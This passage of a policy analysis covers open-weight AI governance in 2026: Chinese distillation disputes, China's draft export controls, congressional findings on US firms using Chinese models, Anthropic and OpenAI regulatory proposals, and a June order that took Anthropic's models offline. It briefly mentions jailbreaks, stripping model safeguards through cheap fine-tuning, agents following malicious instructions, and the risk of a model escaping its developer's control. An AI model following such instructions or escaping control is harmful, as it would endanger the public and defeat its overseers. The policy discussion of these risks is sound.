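On 27 July the Chinese Commerce Ministry countered that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, according to CNA's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples* (2026). American companies do build on Chinese models. Anysphere, for example, based a Cursor model on Kimi, but it started from weights that Moonshot had published, which isn't distillation. China has also begun to argue that banning distillation would be an unfair trade practice, according to the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's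 Version of It*.

Chinese officials were more conciliatory in private. At talks in Chengdu in July, they defended distillation as a standard technique but said they were open to acting against it where it amounted to intellectual property theft. A US official told Reuters that they made no concrete commitments.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which Anthropic accused of distilling Claude, had not replied publicly to Anthropic when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In April, the same three companies and Alibaba did not immediately answer questions about a congressional investigation, according to Jones (2026) in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*.

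### How the companies have adapted

Some companies' newer licences require certain large commercial users to negotiate a separate agreement, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). The committee sees this as the start of a plan to profit from dependence on the companies' models. Meta's Llama licences had a similar condition, so an ordinary wish for revenue explains the requirement just as well.

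American companies can host Chinese open-weight models themselves, which helps keep users' data out of China but does not change how the models behave. *Red Lines*, a report that argues for tougher American policy, cites a finding that agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions.

Developers could address that kind of complaint by publishing safety evaluations. Z.ai has done the most in this area, writing a risk framework with Concordia AI and releasing GLM-5.3 in stages.

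Moving abroad does not fully protect a company from Chinese regulators. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved from China to Singapore and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta. A Chinese security review led to the deal being reversed, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Manus was not an open-weight developer, but the Chinese government could presumably treat one the same way.

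### What China requires of an open release

China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public in China. A lab that only posted weights for foreigners might avoid them, but the leading labs also serve Chinese users. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment recalls that companies held back models for three to six months in 2023 while regulators worked out the first approvals. The process has since become more like registration, though developers still have to run and submit many tests, mostly on political and social content.

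These tests contribute to the companies' problems abroad. A developer may train a model to avoid certain political subjects, and the published weights retain that training. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House Select Committee on China, objects that "China's censorship regime" trained the models. A developer could publish a separate version for foreign users, but it would have to pay for the extra training and testing.

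China has no general AI law yet, so it hasn't decided what such a law would require of open releases. Its standards body has begun drafting rules on releasing and reusing open models, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*.

The commerce and science ministries published the most important proposal so far on 16 October 2026, a draft list of export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. A large model's weights, source code and other core technology would need an export licence if the model was trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, had at least 2 trillion weights, or ranked in the world's top ten on measures such as performance, safety or usage.

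The second condition would matter most at first. ChinaTalk reports estimates that no released Chinese model had reached 10²⁶ training operations by 20 October, and that the largest had used about a fifth of that. Four had passed 2 trillion weights, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. Like DeepSeek-V3, these models have many weights but used relatively little training computation. The third condition is vague because rankings disagree and the draft does not name one.

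Whether a company would need a licence also depends on how it takes the model abroad. The table is based on the Commerce Ministry's answers to reporters, which the Chinese technology site ITHome published.

| What the company does with a restricted model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| Makes further use of technology that is already public | Not controlled |
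| Runs the model on its own cloud servers abroad | Licence, which may be automatic |
| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
| Lets foreigners use it through an app or API | Not controlled |

Releasing the weights to everyone would therefore be easier than supplying them to one foreign bank, as was also the case under the American export rule of January 2025.

The draft was open for public comment until 15 November and was still a proposal on 17 November, when the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal (2026) published an analysis. One part, which requires companies to register before exporting any technology on the list, had been in force since 16 October. The firm gives licensing model weights to a foreign company as an example of an export. It is less clear whether posting weights on a public site also counts. ChinaTalk points out that the form asks about exports without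 a contract, which may refer to open releases.

The Chinese government has not stopped companies from publishing weights, even though it discussed limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in the summer. In July MacCarthy expected China to require its most capable models to be closed, but the October draft is much milder. Under the draft, officials would still learn of releases in advance and have a procedure they could later tighten. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads the draft as a signal that the government can stop the outflow of weights when it chooses.

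The government has good reasons to wait. Open models spread Chinese technology without anyone having to sell it. Rakuten AI 3.0, which was launched as Japan's largest model and received some public money, turned out to be based on DeepSeek V3, and Singapore's Sea-Lion is based on Qwen. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the research firm Trivium, thinks only a major security incident could change the government's mind.

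The draft would also ban outright the export of some AI technology for generating malicious code. It might be unclear whether the ban covers a model with strong enough hacking capabilities. If it does, an automatic licence would presumably not help.

### What American companies told Congress

In April 2026 Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, the Republican chairman of the House Homeland Security Committee, began investigating American companies that use Chinese models. They published their findings on 20 November. They also asked whether companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026).

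Airbnb told the committees that it runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 daily exchanges with guests and hosts, and one summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash had approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one of them could take six months, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). That model was embedded in a larger system, so the estimate may not be typical.

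Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer anything. Spending is therefore a poor measure of how widely Americans use Chinese models, and financial sanctions on the developers would not interrupt any payments from either company. The committees accepted that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending data to China.

In their first group of recommendations, "Build the American Alternative", the committees call for a national effort to develop open-weight models. They found that no American model offered the price and performance companies wanted. Meta had released Muse Spark Open a month earlier, but it was worse than Kimi K3 at coding.

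Other recommendations would restrict Chinese models where a failure would matter most. The government would keep them out of federal systems and contract work, remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, and stop funding them through cybersecurity grants, according to Yeni Safak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. Suppliers would also have to be able to identify the models in their products through a list of AI components, according to Smalley (2026) in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. None of the three companies immediately commented on the findings.

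### Should the United States restrict Chinese models?

Garbarino and Moolenaar compare Chinese models to Huawei network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. DoorDash's estimate supports part of the comparison, and a renamed derivative of a Chinese model is harder to find than Huawei equipment. But a company that has downloaded Qwen can keep using its copy and depends on China only for newer versions.

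The case for limits is more persuasive on security. The committees cite an American developer's finding that a new Z.ai model could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, five months after Anthropic judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. They estimate that someone could strip the safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. They also point to breaches at several South Korean banks in the autumn, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

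However, a ban on American use would not have stopped that attacker, so the breaches support testing new models quickly and strengthening defences more than they support a ban. *Red Lines* recommends that the Commerce Department publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a Chinese release, which leaves assessors very little time to seriously test whether the model can be retrained for harm.

A broad ban would also deprive businesses and researchers of models they use. MacCarthy cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many models. Among scientific papers from the first half of 2026 that relied on a single family of language models, 22% used Qwen and 8.6% used Llama, according to Dunivin's *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026). Much of this use is in China, though. Among papers with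 no visible Chinese link, about 9% used a Chinese open-weight model and 18.5% used another open-weight model, after adjustment for factors such as research field.

Penalties for distillation have a different drawback, which is that it is hard to prove what one model learned from another. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reports that advocates fear treating distillation as theft would in practice restrict open models whose developers copied nothing. Penalties for using fake accounts would avoid much of this problem, since investigators could rely on account records instead of guessing from a model's answers.

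Hsu, in *China's AI Has Winning Formula*, opposes a ban and wants the United States and its allies to release open models on a dependable schedule, so that companies can count on the next version. Garbarino and Moolenaar recommend something similar. This approach addresses the kind of dependence that downloaded weights create, but it would take longer than a ban and be very expensive.

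## How does their approach differ from that of closed developers?

Open-weight developers mainly ask governments not to restrict the release of weights. The two leading closed developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, want the government to test the most capable models before release, and Anthropic would also let it block dangerous ones. A closed developer can monitor, repair or withdraw a model after release, but a government can also order it to do so, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026. The groups overlap a good deal, because OpenAI, Google and Meta publish the weights of some models and keep others closed.

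| Point | Open-weight developers | Closed developers |
|---|---|---|
| Rules they ask for | No ban or early limits on releasing weights; protections tied to demonstrated harm | Tests before release; Anthropic would let the government block a model, OpenAI would not |
| Safeguards they offer | Filtered training data, trained refusals, licence terms | The same kinds of training, plus classifiers, monitoring and account bans |
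| Evidence for a regulator | Weights that anyone can test after release, but little information about use | Records of use, but outside tests need the developer's cooperation |
| Action after an incident | Publish a corrected version, warn users, ask hosts to delete copies | Repair, restrict or withdraw the model for everyone |
| Who pays for safety after release | Mostly the companies that run the model | Mostly the developer, and customers when it blocks requests or withdraws the model |

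### Anthropic's proposals

Dario Amodei published Anthropic's position on open weights on 27 July 2026, after critics accused the company of wanting a ban to protect its business. He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He argued that stopping American companies from using Chinese models would not stop attackers, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He proposed chip controls, action against distillation and mandatory safety tests instead.

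Amodei wants the United States to stop selling advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling. China can make only a limited number of such chips, so he thinks it can't build more powerful models than America's without American chips. Chip controls would also hamper the training of foreign open-weight models, which the United States has few other legal ways to restrict. He also wants action against industrial-scale distillation because it lets Chinese labs make up for some of the chips they lack.

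The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and alignment (whether a model reliably does what its developers intend). They would apply to all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, but not to less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. Amodei wants test results to be used to judge whether an open release is riskier than a closed one. He cites the modular training method from AE Studio and Anthropic as one way open weights might become safer. He accepts that testing would have to be global to work, and thinks China might cooperate against biological weapons out of self-interest.

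Anthropic's more detailed rules would miss some capable models. In June, Anthropic (2026) published its *Advanced AI Framework*, which would cover developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, but only if their annual AI revenue exceeded $500 million or their annual AI research and development budget exceeded $1 billion. Meta would almost certainly be covered. A start-up with $40 million in revenue that spent $420 million on computing to train a huge model probably would not, however dangerous the model was. Anthropic suggests that a threshold based on capabilities might make sense later.

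Covered developers would have to publish a risk report every six months, hire an independent evaluator and report critical incidents within 15 days. The framework does not exempt open weights from these duties, and its definition of a critical incident, which includes the "unauthorized, deliberate, malicious modification" of a model's weights, would suit them badly. A permissive licence such as Apache 2.0 authorises modifications in advance, so a developer using one might have nothing to report when someone removes the model's refusals, while a developer whose licence forbids harmful changes might have to report every case it discovers.

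In October, Anthropic circulated a draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters the bill represents the framework's proposals. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) uses the framework's size thresholds to describe which developers the rules would cover.

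Only the Commerce Department could block a model, and it would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe. Catastrophe would mean over $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 people dead or seriously hurt, the same thresholds California uses. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

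The draft's requirement that a risk be imminent fits closed models better than open ones. With a hosted model, the government can wait until the danger is close and then have the developer shut the model down. Nobody can reverse an open release, so the government has to act before publication, when the first serious attack may be months away and the attacker is still unknown. A judge might well call that danger foreseeable but not imminent, so the draft could make open releases the hardest to stop.

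Safety advocates criticised the draft for other reasons. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it legally harder to block a dangerous model. Under the draft, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, but they would certify themselves and developers could pay them. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Anthropic had warned of the same problem in June, when it suggested licensing or rating evaluators and assigning some at random.

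The draft would also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. In June, Anthropic had said Congress should do this only if the federal rules were at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework. After the criticism, Anthropic told lawmakers that the wording was "not precise enough" and that the company would rewrite it. Despite his criticism, Bullock called the proposal "pretty reasonable" and said other leading labs had done less.

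### OpenAI's position and the Massachusetts bill

OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), published on 3 June, would require the most capable models to undergo evaluation by CAISI, the government's testing centre, before public release. CAISI would only recommend changes, "not ... approve or block deployments" (quoted by longform.social). The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) contrasts this with Anthropic's framework, published eight days later, which would let the government block or reverse a release.

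An open-weight developer would find OpenAI's plan fairly easy to accept, since it could release its model regardless of the evaluation's results. The lack of a power to block releases would also matter most for open weights, because the government could not recall them later.

OpenAI also wants independent audits, incident reports, strong security and protection for whistleblowers. In *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wants states to pass closely matching laws until Congress acts, and to leave highly technical national security reviews to federal experts. Lehane calls this "reverse federalism" and warns that a patchwork of laws would particularly burden start-ups.

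OpenAI's position on open weights is less clear. When it released gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI argued that powerful open models would spread AI on "US-led rails" and give undecided countries a reason to choose democratic AI. Microsoft and Nvidia made the same argument almost a year later in their letter, which OpenAI signed in July 2026. A spokesperson told Axios that month that OpenAI supports open source as part of "democratizing access", but within a national framework. The company had not explained how such a framework would treat open weights. The framework might impose anything from a quick test to a limit on which models companies may publish.

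OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed more openly in Massachusetts, where the state Senate added AI rules to an economic development bill. EIN Presswire's *Fact Sheet & Highlights* describes a July draft that required large developers to have safety frameworks and let the attorney general sue violators, but left outside audits for a commission to consider. Anthropic had already endorsed a stronger version that required independent tests every six months and public reports of the results. Axios reports that OpenAI endorsed a weaker version without those tests.

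The Massachusetts Senate passed a requirement for independent testing on 24 July. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that testing would be required every four months and that OpenAI and Google opposed the AI provisions. In letters to lawmakers in August, OpenAI recommended annual audits like those in Illinois.

Repeated testing would be less useful for an open model than for a closed one. If an evaluator found a year after release that a new fine-tuning method made the model dangerous, an open-weight developer could do little more than warn hosts and hold back its next model.

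The requirement may never take effect. The House version of the bill has no AI provisions, and negotiators had not agreed on a joint text by 3 December (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). If they don't finish by 5 January 2027, the bill lapses.

### Safeguards and evidence

Anthropic used several safeguards for Fable 5 because it did not expect any one of them to be perfect. It tried to ensure that successful jailbreaks would be narrow or require substantial resources, and it monitored use to detect and stop those that worked. Before launch, Anthropic and outside testers, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute, spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden tasks.

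A low jailbreak rate is useful evidence about a hosted service. Before an open release, a regulator should ask for a worst-case fine-tuning test, like OpenAI's test of gpt-oss, and should not accept the jailbreak rate as a substitute.

Closed developers have better evidence about actual misuse, because they can count suspicious requests, trace them to accounts and see whether a new safeguard reduces them.

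Outsiders can check an open-weight developer's claims about a published model without the developer's cooperation. Anthropic's framework would partly make up for the lack of such checks on closed models by giving evaluators its unredacted risk report, access to its most capable models and answers to reasonable questions. The evaluators would then publish a review, including any disagreement with Anthropic about the level of risk.

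### What control meant in June 2026

On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a more advanced version with tightly limited access. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone that evening. ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), an Associated Press report, called the order the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

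Because Anthropic controlled its models, it could respond within hours, then train a new classifier and restore the models in stages. Reuters reported that some trusted American organisations could use Mythos 5 again from 28 June, three days before Fable 5 returned for everyone.

But the same control exposed Anthropic to an order it considered unjustified. The letter did not detail the government's concern, which Anthropic believed was a jailbreak that consisted largely of asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said that the flaws in the demonstration were minor and already known, and that it had found that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. Open-weight developers use the same kind of argument from marginal risk. The government did not publish its evidence, so this description of it is Anthropic's own.

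The government gained lasting promises from the episode. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on the release of future models, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). OpenAI also delayed the wide release of GPT-5.6 after talks with the government, at first giving it only to vetted partners. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he disliked having the government pick his customers.

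Anthropic had long supported a government power to block unsafe models, and had apparently published its framework the day before the June order. It objected that the government had acted without a transparent process set out in law. Its October draft would provide one, but the June order would probably have failed the draft's standard of proof. By Anthropic's account of the evidence, a judge was unlikely to find an imminent risk of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Hashim sees this standard as a dangerous weakness in the bill, but it would have protected Anthropic from losing its best models for nearly three weeks.

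Open-weight developers could draw opposite lessons from the order. No government can switch off every copy of their models, which is a good selling point for customers who lost access to Fable. But this also gives governments more reason to intervene before publication. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, thought it was reasonable for the signatories of the July letter to worry about sudden restrictions, given what happened to Fable.

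### Who bears the cost

A closed developer pays for classifiers, monitoring staff and repairs, and can spread the cost over its customers. This approach has other drawbacks for customers. Many Fable users complained that the safeguards were too broad, and users had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. They also lost access to the model in June, although almost none of them can have been involved in the jailbreak.

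When a hospital runs an open model, it has to supply its own filters and monitoring. A large hospital may do this well because it knows its own risks, but thousands of small organisations would each have to repeat work that a closed developer does once, and some will skip it. If someone uses an open model to attack a third party, the victim may struggle to get compensation, since the attacker may be anonymous and the developer may not be liable for a modified version of its model.

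Park (2026), in *White House AI framework excludes open-weight models from federal security review*, argues that closed labs face 30-day delays and compliance costs while open models are released without any federal check. The August framework is voluntary, so this overstates the legal difference, but a closed lab might still hesitate to refuse a government that had taken Anthropic's models offline two months earlier.

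### Do closed developers want rules that shut out competitors?

David Sacks and other critics argue that safety rules for open models could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for others to release anything. Closed developers have a commercial motive to support such rules. Before OpenAI and Google signed the letter, The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* named OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as the companies that would gain most from a crackdown. Customers who could no longer use a cheap Chinese model would have to buy something else, and some would presumably buy Anthropic's Claude.

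Amodei admits that banning American businesses from using open models would protect companies like his from competition, but says that this has never been his goal. His proposals are better evidence of his motives than this statement, because Anthropic would be unlikely to propose exempting small rivals if it wanted to burden them. If an outside evaluation cost $4 million a year, it would take 10% of the revenue of a start-up earning $40 million, but less than 1% for a company earning $500 million. Anthropic's thresholds would exempt the start-up unless it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

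The Massachusetts bill doesn't fit the simplest version of the charge either, because Anthropic supported frequent tests that it would have had to undergo itself, while OpenAI and Google opposed them. Closed developers were also divided in Illinois. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI supported a bill that would shield leading developers from liability for certain disasters, including the death or serious injury of 100 or more people, and that Anthropic supported an opposing bill. An open-weight developer worried about liability for models that others derive from its own might have preferred the bill OpenAI supported.

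Anthropic's framework would apply the same rule to open and closed models, but the rule would be harder for a powerful open model to meet. The framework suggests that an agency could act when a model poses a significant risk of catastrophe "even taking active safeguards into account". A closed model with dangerous abilities might pass because classifiers block most misuse. The same model might fail if released openly, because users could remove the classifiers.

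Open release adds real risk, so treating it differently may be justified. Doing so would still help Anthropic, which sells only closed models, compete against Meta or any other large company that wanted to publish a similarly capable model. Regulators can limit this advantage by setting the tests themselves and accepting any safeguard that works, including filtered training data or a modular model. They should be more suspicious of rules that penalise open release without testing the model.

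Hashim instead accuses Anthropic of putting its business interests ahead of safety by making regulation too weak in its October bill. The two accusations are hard to apply to the same bill, because a law that made it hard for the government to block any model would do little to keep competitors out. It would, however, suit a company that wanted to avoid a repeat of what happened in June.

### Do chip and cloud companies defend open weights to sell hardware?

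The companies behind the July letter have commercial interests too. The final signatories include the chip makers Nvidia, AMD and Intel, the server makers Dell, Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Lenovo, and cloud providers such as Amazon and CoreWeave. A company that runs an open model needs to buy or rent computers for it. Microsoft and the other signatories also ask policymakers to expand access to computing for start-ups and researchers, and public money for this would probably reach some of these signatories.

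Nvidia has a further interest in the dispute with Anthropic, because the chip export controls Amodei favors would limit its sales. Fortune (2026) notes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has called Chinese open models "excellent" and once said that China would win the AI race. The article places his view of openness closer to Beijing's than to OpenAI's or Anthropic's. A critic could suspect that Nvidia wants to keep Chinese developers as customers, but the July letter doesn't mention chip exports, and a company could sign it while supporting strict limits on them.

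The signatories answer that open weights would increase competition in chips and cloud services as well as in models. This is plausible, because a customer with its own copy of a model can move it to a cheaper host or, with some work, to another company's chips. Nvidia might therefore sell more chips but face more competitors.

Closed models also need enormous numbers of chips, so Nvidia would make money even if nobody published weights. It might still prefer many customers to a few large labs that could bargain for lower prices or design their own chips, as Google does. Nvidia's hardware business probably explains some of the energy behind the campaign, but it doesn't explain why EleutherAI and Mozilla signed or affect whether a hospital benefits from controlling its own model.

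### Where the division breaks down

Google and OpenAI earn money mainly from closed models, but both signed the letter. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* described Anthropic as alone in defending a business model that all three companies depend on. Meta publishes Muse Spark Open but sells access to its stronger Muse Wonder models, and Alibaba has long kept its best Qwen models closed. These companies can argue for both open weights and the protection of closed models without contradicting themselves. Asking how a rule would affect a particular model is therefore more useful than sorting companies into open and closed developers.

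The camps also agree on several points. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reported that both companies oppose such bans. Anthropic and the signatories of the letter want targeted action against unlawful distillation. OpenAI, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz have all asked for national rules instead of differing state laws. In late July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, asked the US government to help develop tools to deliberately slow AI development if necessary.

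Open-weight and closed developers could agree even on mandatory testing. The signatories of the letter praise rigorous evaluation and do not object to tests before release, so a company could sign it and still accept Amodei's third measure. Agreement is harder on what should happen when a model fails a test. Anthropic would let the government stop the release, although its October draft would define that power very narrowly. OpenAI would leave the decision to the developer, which puts it closer to most open-weight companies than to Anthropic.
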